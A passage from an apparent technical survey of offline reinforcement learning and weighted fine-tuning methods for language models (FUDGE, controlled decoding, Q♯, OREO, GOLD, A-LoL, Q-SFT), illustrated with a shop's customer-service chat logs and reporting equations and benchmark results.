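Researchers had steered text with predicted outcomes before ILQL existed. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier on prefixes, each labelled with a property of the finished text, such as whether it is formal. The generator then multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's prediction:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)\;P(\text{success} \mid s, a)$$

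In the router chat, "Have" gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "Which" gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so after normalizing, "Which" rises from 40% to 52%. The exponential rule with $\beta = 5$ raised it further, to 75%.

The rule is an application of Bayes' theorem. If the classifier is perfect and the generator writes the whole text, using the rule at every token produces exactly the successful texts that the base generator could have written, in their original proportions. Failures never appear. So a learner can sometimes get far more than one small improvement from a plain prediction of outcomes. (A customer breaks the guarantee, because the generator cannot choose the customer's words.)

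The classifier needs examples of success. One of Yang and Klein's tasks was to complete a rhyming couplet by Shakespeare with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. Their 10 million training samples from GPT-2 contained almost no correct couplets, so they trained a separate classifier for each condition, rather than one for all three, and added the logarithms of the predictions. This treats the conditions as roughly independent. The steered model succeeded on 44% of 154 lines, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. A shop whose staff rarely solve a fault both quickly and politely could likewise train separate classifiers for speed and politeness, if quick chats and polite chats are each common.

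On a second task, human judges marked 78% of the steered passages as on topic, against 16% for GPT-2, and rated them slightly more fluent. The generator chose from only its 200 most likely tokens at each step, which limits how much a wrong prediction can affect the text.

A classifier trained on human-written text had a smaller effect. Yang and Klein trained one on GYAFC, a collection of formal and informal sentences, and used it to steer a program that translated informal Spanish conversations. Average formality, measured by another classifier, rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations stayed about as accurate. A program that rewrote finished translations raised formality to 0.97 but cut the accuracy score by more than half.

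### The same value, learned in two ways

ILQL and outcome regression estimate different values, so LMRL Gym cannot separate the effect of the choice of value from the effect of the training method. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used both outcome regression and bootstrapping to estimate the same value, the expected reward if the base model writes the rest of the text.

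Their bootstrapped version, CD-Q, uses this target in the middle of a reply:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,V(s')$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $s'$ is the prefix with token $a$ appended. It averages over the tokens that the base model might write, with no maximum, so a wrong value for a very unlikely token has almost no effect. It can also use replies that some other writer produced. Outcome regression measures the right quantity only if the base model wrote the replies.

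Bootstrapping has an advantage when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stopping at every token. Its replies average 100 tokens, but their lengths have a standard deviation of almost 100, so the length of a single reply is a poor estimate of the average. Instead of learning from one reply's outcome, CD-Q averages its own value estimates over the possible next tokens.

Mudgal and colleagues tested reply length as one of their rewards, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and prompts from Reddit conversations. The outcome-trained values predicted length much more noisily than CD-Q's, and the researchers suspect this is why those values worked less well for choosing among candidate blocks of text. With CD-Q, choosing among 6 candidates for each block worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies.

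With a reward for helpful and harmless replies, the difference disappeared. The two value functions picked the reply that people preferred 62.9% and 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that supplied their training scores. Steering one token at a time barely improved this reward with either value function. Choosing among blocks helped substantially, but neither method matched choosing among complete replies. Bootstrapping is therefore not always noisier, at least when it takes an average and the base model's probabilities are known.

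### A better target without bootstrapping

Controlled decoding uses the value of the base model's behaviour, so it has the same blind spot as the film reviews. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯* ("Q-sharp") that a learner can remove this blind spot without bootstrapping if the generator writes the whole text and the goal includes a KL penalty.

The goal is to maximize the expected reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. With one reward $r$ at the end of the text, the best achievable value at a prefix satisfies

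$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta V(s')}$$

This is the soft backup that Jaques and colleagues used in 2019, without discounting. Multiplying by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives

$$e^{\beta V(s)} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{\beta V(s')}$$

So $e^{\beta V}$ at one prefix is a plain average of $e^{\beta V}$ one token later. Each of those is an average over the token after that, and so on until the text ends, where $V$ equals $r$. The whole chain collapses into one average over complete continuations:

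$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r} \mid s\big]$$

The right side contains only the reference model's final rewards. A network can learn how those rewards are distributed by ordinary supervised learning, and the formula then gives the value of a much better policy. The same network works for any $\beta$.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, the value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 - p + p\,e^{\beta})$. With a success rate of 1% and $\beta = 5$, this is $\frac{1}{5}\log(0.99 + 1.48) \approx 0.18$, compared with a plain average of 0.01. The value is higher than the average because a steered generator can succeed more often than the reference model, but it is far below 1 because the generator is penalized for departing from that model.

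Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. One always earns 0.1, and the other earns 1 in 5% of the reference model's attempts and nothing otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding settles on the first branch as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 5$, the formula values the risky branch at 0.42, and the generator learns to take it and pick the token that earns 1. The film reviews give a similar result at $\beta = 10$, where the formula values "wasn't" at 0.77 and "was" still at 0.6.

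When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula ranks tokens in the same order as their plain success rates, but it steers the text strongly where success is rare and only slightly where success is likely. With $\beta = 5$, doubling a success rate from 1% to 2% raises a token's weight by 60%, compared with 5% under controlled decoding. An increase from 80% to 90% raises the weight by only 12%, compared with 65% under controlled decoding.

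The results on mathematics problems fit this pattern. Llama models with 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and a model with 1 billion parameters supplied the values:

| Model and test | No steering | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL divergence, controlled decoding | KL divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
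| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ solved slightly more problems than controlled decoding and stayed much closer to the reference model. On a path-finding puzzle where language models learn to guess the first step, both methods were close to perfect accuracy.

Q♯ adds newly generated solutions to its training data, so it is not purely offline. The steered generator starts each of these solutions, and the reference model finishes it from a random point. The value function therefore trains on prefixes that steering reaches. Most of the benefit came from the first round of collection and training, though. On validation problems, a second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 67.4% to 68.5% on MATH.

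### Rare successes and lucky customers

The formula depends heavily on rare successes. At $\beta = 5$, a successful text counts 148 times as much as a failed one, so when 1% of continuations succeed, they supply 60% of the average. A sample of 100 continuations has a 37% chance of containing no success, in which case the estimated value is 0 instead of 0.18. If the staff solve a certain fault once in 10,000 attempts, the shop needs tens of thousands of chats about that fault to reliably record a solution. If they never solve it, the estimated value stays at 0 whatever $\beta$ is.

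Customers cause a deeper problem because they break Zhou and colleagues' assumption that each token leads to a known next state. The assumption holds when a model writes a solution by itself, but in a chat the next state depends on the customer's reply, which the generator does not control.

Staff can solve half of the chats from each of two prefixes for different reasons. At the first, the outcome depends entirely on the next word, and half of the staff choose the word that works. At the second, half of the customers hang up whatever the staff type. With $\beta = 5$, the correct value is 0.86 at the first, because steering can favour the right word, but only 0.5 at the second. The logged success rate is 50% at both, so the formula gives 0.86 for both, as if the generator could also choose whether the customer hangs up.

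This can lead to bad decisions. If 60% of the customers stay on the line instead of 50%, the formula gives 0.90 for that prefix, and the generator chooses that prefix over the one where the right word always works. Plain outcome regression makes the same mistake because it compares 0.6 with 0.5.

A correct calculation would use the exponential average over the generator's tokens and a plain average over the customer's replies. That requires a separate estimate of the value after each reply, which brings back bootstrapping, but only once per message.

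### Between outcomes and estimates

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, introduced a method that keeps the observed outcome in the target and corrects it for what the generator has learned. The method, OREO, trains a policy and a value function together. With $\beta$ as in the steering rule, the target for the value at step $t$ is

$$R - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i \ge t}\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

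where $R$ is the recorded return and $\pi$ is the policy in training. If the policy has made the rest of a logged text less likely than it was under the reference model, the target rises, because a better writer would probably have done something else. If the policy has made the rest more likely, the target falls by the cost of the KL penalty.

At the prefix where one word decides whether the chat succeeds, the best policy for $\beta = 5$ makes the right word about twice as likely as before and the wrong word about 75 times less likely. A successful chat then gives the target $1 - \frac{1}{5}\log 1.99 \approx 0.86$, and a failed chat gives $0 + \frac{1}{5}\log 75 \approx 0.86$. Both targets equal the correct value, so it no longer matters which of the two chats the logs contain.

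When the customer determines the outcome, the policy has nothing to improve and the ratios stay at 1. Solved chats give a target of 1 and unsolved chats give 0, which regression averages to the correct value of 0.5. OREO can therefore separate the effect of the policy's choices from luck, in principle. Wang, Hao and colleagues state their equation for the case where the next state is known. When customers are unpredictable, the equation holds only on average over their replies, so a network trained on each long prefix only once still has to combine information from similar chats.

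The method depends less on the model's own estimates because its target never takes a maximum or uses the value of an unseen token. But the target still includes the policy's own probabilities, so errors in the policy will distort the value function, which in turn trains the policy.

In the mathematics tests, OREO used both failed and successful solutions written by language models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 77.3% of GSM8K problems and 52.5% of MATH problems after training with OREO, compared with 74.9% and 50.3% after fine-tuning on successful solutions alone. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the gap was wider in unfamiliar rooms, where OREO completed 79.1% of tasks and fine-tuning on successes completed 68.7%. In familiar rooms the two were nearly equal, at 80.7% and 79.3%.

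The separate value function was useful on its own. In one problem, its estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after the solution took a wrong step. Using it to choose among partial solutions raised accuracy on a sample of MATH problems by 17.9% relative to the trained model's ordinary answers. Applying the training equation only to the whole response worked less well than applying it at every token, so the estimates for partial texts contributed to the result. None of these tasks involves a person whose replies vary from one attempt to the next.

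Later studies, including work by Manvi and colleagues in 2026, have continued to combine recorded outcomes with new text. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) discusses OREO alongside A\*-PO, which first estimates the optimal values offline, then trains the policy by regression on one new answer per prompt. The shop could attempt the offline stage with its logs, but the second stage would need a score for every new reply.

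## Can ordinary fine-tuning methods do the same work?

Steering requires values for tokens that nobody wrote, whether the value function learned from recorded outcomes or from its own estimates. Ordinary fine-tuning needs no such values, because it only adjusts how likely a model is to write the tokens in the dataset. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of each logged token's probability, and many offline methods simply multiply it by a weight:

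$$-\sum_t w_t\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Plain imitation gives all the training text a weight of 1. For single replies, choosing better weights can achieve much of what a value function would. But weighted fine-tuning can credit a reply for a good outcome that was due to luck, and it tends to undervalue good replies that people seldom wrote.

### Keeping only the successes

Filtered fine-tuning gives a weight of 1 to chats with a high return and 0 to the rest. In the 100 router chats, the staff solved 62, and 32 of those continued with "Which". A model trained on the 62 successes therefore types "Which" 52% of the time, up from the staff's 40%. With enough data, the filtered model's probabilities are

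$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Yang and Klein's classifier produces the same distribution while the generator writes, so filtering achieves the effect without a classifier.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a link to reinforcement learning. Let $u$ be the new policy's probability of a text divided by the behaviour policy's. The new policy's expected reward is the average of $uR$ over the dataset, and $u$ is never less than $1 + \log u$, so

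$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[uR] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\big[R\,(1 + \log u)\big]$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, the right side is the filtered fine-tuning objective plus a constant, so making successful texts more likely raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound becomes loose as the policy changes. For example, a successful text that is now ten times as likely contributes 10 to the left side and 3.3 to the right. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Qin and Springenberg's remedy, which weights the loss by the ratio of new to old probability and keeps that ratio between 0.2 and 1.8.

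Filtering discards the unsolved chats, so a bad token loses probability only when successful chats with similar prefixes contain a different token. Distribution shift also remains, though in a milder form. No inflated value pushes the generator towards "Invoice", but if the generator produces it anyway, the filtered data contain even fewer similar chats than the full logs to show how to recover.

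### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, kept the failures by giving the model the return as an extra input:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

With return-conditioned supervised learning, the shop would label each training chat "solved" or "unsolved" and always give the model the label "solved" when it talks to customers. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that with unlimited data such a model reweights the behaviour policy by how often each action led to the requested return. For rewards of 0 or 1, this is the same formula as the filtered model's. Any advantage over filtering must come from what the network learns from unsolved chats when data are limited.

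The formula also fixes how far the model moves from the staff's habits. Suppose the staff give a poor reply in 90% of chats and solve 10% of those chats, and give a good reply in the other 10% and solve 90% of those. Each reply accounts for half of the successes, so a model that copies successes gives each reply half the time and solves 50% of its chats. Always giving the good reply would solve 90%. Steering with correct values and $\beta = 5$ would choose the good reply 86% of the time.

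Luck can do more damage when rewards take several values. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. A model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not help, because half of the recorded gambles did return 1, and a model asked for that return imitates only those.

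A shop that rewarded speed could have this problem. Staff who guess at the cause of a fault sometimes fix it in one message and otherwise lose the customer, so a model asked for the fastest solutions would copy the guesses.

Paster and colleagues prove that such a model reliably achieves a requested outcome only if the environment responds to the same actions in the same way in the records that achieved the outcome as in the full dataset. Customer service chats violate this condition because patient customers are more common in solved chats. Their method, ESPER, groups records so that knowing a record's group does not help predict the environment's responses. It then conditions on the group's average return, which removes most of the effect of luck. In the game Connect Four, where the maximum score is 1, ESPER scored 0.99, ordinary return conditioning 0.80 and conservative Q-learning 0.61.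 In the puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.70.

When a model writes a single reply, no customer intervenes, and this source of luck disappears. The requested return must still be common enough in the data. If a share $\alpha$ of the records achieves it and the environment departs from its predictable behaviour with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the requested and the achieved return by

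$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

for a task of $H$ steps and unlimited data. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the gap vanishes, but a small $\alpha$ still makes the policy hard to learn from a finite dataset. In one of their examples, the environment is fully predictable and the learner still needs about $10^{H/2}$ records to prefer the better first action, or 10 billion for 20 steps. Bootstrapping avoids this by combining single steps from different records, an advantage that mostly disappears in text, where prefixes seldom recur.

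Return conditioning also requires its own form of extrapolation. Late in a chat that is going badly, the input still contains the label "solved", although the staff may never have solved a similar chat. The network then has to extrapolate from other chats to predict what a successful writer would do.

### Favouring the tokens a model expects

GOLD, from Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, uses the weight

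$$w_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{Q}_t$$

where $\hat{Q}_t$ is the return from that token onwards. The weight comes from importance sampling, which would multiply the ratios of new to old probability over the whole text so far. Pang and He found the full product hard to train with, so they kept only the current token's ratio. They did not know the human writers' probabilities either, and replaced them with a constant.

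Plain fine-tuning raises a logged token's score in proportion to $1 - \pi$, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expects. With GOLD and a return of 1, the push is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, and for a token with a probability of 50%, from 0.5 to 0.25. (In practice, Pang and He tried minimum weights of up to 0.2.)

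GOLD's training data were human-written reference texts, with no examples of failure. One version of GOLD treats every reference as equally good. The others use a fine-tuned model's own probabilities as rewards, so an unusual reference counts for less. On a task of writing questions about a passage, the version that adds up these probabilities raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the human question, from 14.23 with plain fine-tuning to 16.10. With BART, a stronger pretrained model, BLEU rose from 20.68 to 21.98. Human judges preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of 200 comparisons and plain fine-tuning's in 28.5%. Training the weaker model further on its own output raised BLEU only slightly, from 14.23 to 14.55 after plain fine-tuning and from 16.10 to 16.38 after GOLD.

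GOLD's drawback is that it covers less of what people write. Perplexity on held-out human questions rose from 29 to 158 for the weaker model and from 6.0 to 7.7 for BART, which means that GOLD gives some human-written tokens very low probabilities. Unlike steering, GOLD seldom favors odd tokens, but it may unlearn a good question that only one expert in the data asks.

GOLD's questions also stayed about equally good at every length, while those from plain fine-tuning got worse beyond 14 words. This may be because a model that concentrates on probable tokens makes fewer early mistakes. Pang and He instead attribute it to training on prefixes that the model itself would produce. That is less likely, because all the training prefixes come from human text, and keeping only the current token's ratio removes the correction for that difference.

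### Replies that beat expectations

A-LoL, from Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, treats a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. Its weight is

$$w = \big(R - V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward that the reference model usually gets for that prompt. Training discards any reply that scores below this expectation. A reply that scores 0.6 on a hard question stays if the model usually gets 0.4, while one that scores 0.6 on an easy question goes if the model usually gets 0.7. A fixed threshold would treat the two alike. With the shop's rewards of 0 and 1, A-LoL keeps the same chats as filtering but gives more weight to successes in difficult cases.

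A-LoL does learn a value function, but only for prompts, so it never takes a maximum over tokens, which would tend to select tokens whose values are overestimated. The method limits the probability ratio to a narrow range around 1 because training is otherwise unstable. To estimate $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$, Baheti and colleagues had the reference model answer validation prompts and scored the answers automatically. The shop has no automatic score for new replies, so it would have to use logged outcomes.

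The test on human text used 88,000 popular Reddit replies, with vote scores of at least 66, and 87,000 unpopular ones, with scores of −6 or below. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, including fluency, safety and the predicted chance of upvotes. A model trained on the popular replies scored 2.93, and the best version of A-LoL raised this to 3.28. On the unpopular replies, A-LoL raised the score from 2.87 to 3.18 while discarding 48% of them. By these measures, many of the unpopular replies were still useful for training. But the same automatic scores served as both the training reward and the test result, so people might not have rated the models' replies as highly.

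The second task used pairs of replies written by language models, and people had marked which reply in each pair they preferred. A-LoL's versions averaged rewards of 56.4 to 57.9, compared with 51.9 for plain fine-tuning, 54.8 for reward-weighted fine-tuning and 58.6 for DPO. Online training with PPO reached only 48.0.

### A comparison on customer-service replies

Sodhi and colleagues compared several of these methods in a setting close to the shop's. They used three collections of human conversations. ABCD has more than 10,000 retail customer-service chats, MultiWOZ 2.2 covers bookings and travel, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 conversations about cinema tickets. They trained DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, on the human replies, then had it write five new replies at each point in the conversations. The offline dataset combined these with the original human replies.

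A reply got a reward of 1 if an automatic measure of meaning put its similarity to the human reply at 0.6 or more, and 0 otherwise. Average rewards after training on 80% of the dataset were:

| Method | ABCD | MultiWOZ 2.2 | TaskMaster-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuning on all the replies | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.450 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.307 | 0.179 | 0.453 |
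| Return-conditioned model | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.460 |

Part of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself, not from the rewards. On MultiWOZ, fine-tuning on all the replies, good and bad, produced about two-thirds of the improvement that filtering did. On ABCD, with the larger GPT-2 medium model, fine-tuning on all the replies raised the reward from 0.278 to 0.309, compared with 0.331 for filtering and 0.334 for return conditioning.

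Return conditioning did best when the models trained on only 20% of the ABCD dataset, scoring 0.299 compared with 0.281 for filtering. This fits the idea that a network can learn from failures, although on TaskMaster-3 every method scored below the base model with that little data.

Sodhi and colleagues found implicit language Q-learning more effective as a ranker than as a generator, so they used it to choose among the base model's replies. On ABCD it scored 0.285, compared with 0.251 for ranking by the base model's own probabilities. Used the same way, return conditioning scored 0.257 and filtering 0.266. On TaskMaster-3, return conditioning was marginally ahead of Q-learning, 0.442 to 0.439. On ABCD, all these ranking methods scored lower than the return-conditioned model did when it generated its own replies, which was 0.321.

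Five people rated replies to 100 ABCD prefixes on scales from 1 to 3, with one person for each prefix:

| Method | Similarity to the human reply | Relevance to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Return-conditioned model | 2.36 | 2.85 |

Both trained models were significantly better than the base model on both scales. In one chat, the customer said they did not know their account ID. The base model and the filtered model still asked for it, but the return-conditioned model did not.

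Training on newly generated text gave mixed results. In a separate comparison, PPO scored 0.274 on ABCD, slightly below the base model, while return conditioning scored 0.314. PPO was also behind on the other two datasets and took 1.95 hours per pass through the data, compared with 1.24 for return conditioning and 0.48 for filtering. But Quark, which repeats return conditioning on newly generated replies, had overtaken the fixed-data version by the fifth pass.

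The results support simple methods for a narrow task. Each decision was a single reply, the model being trained had written most of the data, and replies were rewarded for resembling the human employee's. A reply that solved the problem better than the employee's would have scored 0 if it had a different meaning.

### Storing values in token probabilities

Hong and colleagues designed Q-SFT for longer tasks. It brings back Q-learning and steering but trains the values with a loss much like ordinary fine-tuning. For a logged token $a$, the loss is

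$$-\,T\log p(a \mid s)\;-\;\frac{1-T}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{a' \ne a}\log p(a' \mid s), \qquad T = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s')}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Plain fine-tuning would put all the weight on the logged token. Q-SFT gives that token a weight equal to its estimated value, $T$, and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. A failed chat therefore moves probability away from the tokens in it.

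The loss is smallest when $p$ equals the average of these weights over the data:

$$p(a \mid s) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,T(s,a) + \sum_{a' \ne a}\pi_\beta(a' \mid s)\,\frac{1 - T(s,a')}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

The sum is nonnegative when $T \le 1$, so $p \ge \pi_\beta T$. At the last token, $T$ is the expected reward, which is also the true value $Q^*$, so $p \ge \pi_\beta Q^*$. Dividing by $\pi_\beta$ shows that the target passed back to the previous token is at least the best true value at the last token. The same argument gives the lower bound for earlier tokens.

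For the upper bound, suppose $T$ is at least $1/(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$. The sum is then at most $(1-\pi_\beta)T$, so $p$ is at most $T$. At the last token, this gives

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; p(a \mid s) \;\le\; Q^*(s,a)$$

Hong and colleagues extend the upper bound to earlier tokens, but that step of the proof fails because $T$ can exceed the true value at those tokens. Suppose each unseen token receives about 0.00002 of the spread-out probability and the base generator gives one of them a probability of one in a million. The next target divides the first number by the second, giving a value of about 20, when the largest possible reward is 1. Limiting the maximum to tokens that people typed reasonably often would remove most of this error.

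For a good token with a value of 0.8 and a behaviour probability of 0.01, the lower bound is 0.008. At the last token, $p$ is almost exactly 0.008, because the probability spread across a large vocabulary adds very little to any one token. So $p$ is roughly how often people chose a token multiplied by how well it worked. Filtered fine-tuning learns the same product, rescaled to sum to 1.

In the router chat, if $T$ is the success rate (0.5 for "Have" and 0.8 for "Which"), the learned values $p$ are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for "Have" and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "Which". Q-SFT then steers an ordinary fine-tuned model with $e^{\beta p}$. At $\beta = 5$, this raises the probability of "Which" from 40% to only 42%, compared with 75% when steering uses the true values. If the staff had typed "Have" 70% of the time, the learned values would be 0.35 and 0.24, and steering would favour the worse word. This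 bias toward words the staff typed often also helps against "Invoice", which cannot get a high $p$ if nobody types it.

Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with plain fine-tuning and ILQL, partly on tasks from LMRL Gym. The first three rows show average returns, and the rest show success rates in simulated household tasks from ALFWorld:

| Task | Fine-tuning | ILQL | Q-SFT | Prompted larger model |
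|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 | −4.96 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 | −13.2 |
| Pick up an object | 38% | 28% | 39% | 45% |
| Examine | 15% | 7% | 21% | 19% |
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 19% | 17% |
| Heat | 11% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| Cool | 0% | 2% | 18% | 12% |
| Pick up two objects | 18% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

Q-SFT beat plain fine-tuning on every task, though sometimes only slightly. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so gaps of a few percentage points in the household tasks could be due to chance, but the gains in the cleaning and cooling tasks are too large for chance to explain. On Wordle, Q-SFT and ILQL performed about equally well. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, plain fine-tuning 0.55, and an offline version of ArCHer, another value-based method, 0.57.

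GPT-3.5 and game programs, not people, produced the training data for the Q-SFT tests. The tests also lack a comparison with filtered fine-tuning, which would show how much Q-SFT gains from passing values back through the text.

### Do new value heads waste pretraining?

Hong and colleagues attribute ILQL's weakness to a mismatch between pretraining and value learning. ILQL's value heads start from random weights, while Q-SFT starts from the pretrained token probabilities. Their evidence is the test on a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, in which Q-SFT improved more than ILQL when GPT-2 was replaced with versions about two and five times as large.

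The test result is consistent with the explanation but does not isolate it, because the two methods also differ in their losses and targets. In the chess and Wordle experiments, both methods started from random weights, so Q-SFT's better result at chess cannot come from making better use of pretraining. A cleaner test would initialize ILQL's Q head with the language model's output weights and change nothing else.

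The loss may explain part of the difference. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced the squared error in value learning with a classification loss. They divided the range of possible values into bins and trained the network to predict a probability for each bin. For a target of 0.62, their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads probability over about six bins centred near 0.62. The estimated value is the average of the bins, weighted by predicted probability. The network still needs a new output layer, so this method does not reuse a language model's token probabilities.

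On Wordle games from Snell and colleagues' dataset, a transformer with 125 million parameters guessed the word in one turn about 40% more often when trained by classification than with squared error, at one setting of the conservative term. In offline training on 40 Atari games, value functions trained with squared error stopped improving once the network passed 34 layers, while those trained by classification kept improving. Language pretraining cannot explain the Atari result. ILQL's squared-error loss may therefore limit how much it gains from larger models, even if its new heads also waste some pretraining.

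Farebrother and colleagues also found that a network with bins but a squared-error loss did no better than an ordinary one, so the output format alone was not enough. When they added random noise to the rewards in offline Atari data, performance fell more slowly with classification than with squared error. That is encouraging for a shop whose outcomes depend partly on luck. But classification only keeps estimates within the range of the bins, and a network can still give "Invoice" a value of 0.9 in a place where nobody ever typed it.

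### Weighted fine-tuning since 2025

Recent work has mostly studied how much a model should learn from each good example. *GFT* (2026) shows that plain fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the model samples its own replies and gets a reward only for reproducing the human one. This equivalence requires weighting each rewarded sample by one divided by its probability. A human reply that the model would write once in 1,000 attempts therefore gets a weight of 1,000, which can make training unstable.

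*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) counters this by multiplying each token's loss by the model's own probability of that token. This is GOLD's rule with every return set to 1, so it carries the same risk for rare good replies. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that a logged token's low probability is ambiguous. In the shop's logs, such a token might belong to a typing error or to the best diagnostic question anyone asked, and the probability alone cannot distinguish them.

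Other schemes use information beyond the single token. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) subtracts the model's current success rate on a prompt from the reward of 1, so that problems the model already solves count for less. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights tokens by the ratio of the model's probability to the original writer's, to give later online training a better start. This requires knowing the writer's probabilities, which we don't for text written by the shop's staff. *PG-SFT* (October 2026) measures how much easier a turn is to predict given a hint about the action it contains. It keeps the model closer to the base model's probabilities on turns where the hint helps little.

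These schemes treat the logged text as worth imitating, so the shop would first need to separate its solved chats from its unsolved ones. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* instead weights each simulated conversation by its reward. Andukuri and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned only on the most rewarding conversations. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* learns the weights, which helped most when real data were scarce. But it still gives each conversation a single weight, so it cannot distinguish an employee's good question from the bad advice that followed it.

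## What do fresh samples from the generator add?

Filtering, reweighting and steering all rely on data collected before the new generator wrote anything. Fresh samples with rewards show what reward the generator's own text receives, including text whose value the value function overestimates.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the base generator gives a bad token a probability of 1%, and a wrong value estimate causes steering at $\beta = 2$ to raise it to 73%. The shop's logs contain no outcome for the token because the staff never typed it at this point. But about seven in ten new live chats that reach this point will contain it. If those chats fail, training on them lowers the estimate, and stronger steering towards the bad token produces more of these chats to train on.

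Underestimates last longer than overestimates. If the value function wrongly rates a good token 1 point below the alternative, steering at $\beta = 4$ cuts the token's probability from 30% to 0.8%. The generator then samples it about once in 130 visits to that prefix, so fresh samples seldom correct the error.

Live chats also take up real customers' time. Most methods that use fewer resources replace the customer, the reward or both with a program's output.

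### Checking how far the generator has moved

Even fresh text without a reward can be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of learning from pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on the pairs. The generator then writes new replies, and training raises their estimated reward minus a KL penalty. DPO skips the reward model and trains the generator on the pairs alone. Researchers had often treated the two as equivalent because both start from the same data and objective.

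DPO's estimate of a reply's reward is implicit in the generator's probabilities:

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Song and colleagues give an example with three possible replies, of which the reference model writes only two. Take $\beta = 10$ and suppose that DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by just 0.05 each. Both then get $e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$ of the probability they should have, and the other 39% goes to the third reply, which nobody has judged. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between the rewards of the two replies in a pair.

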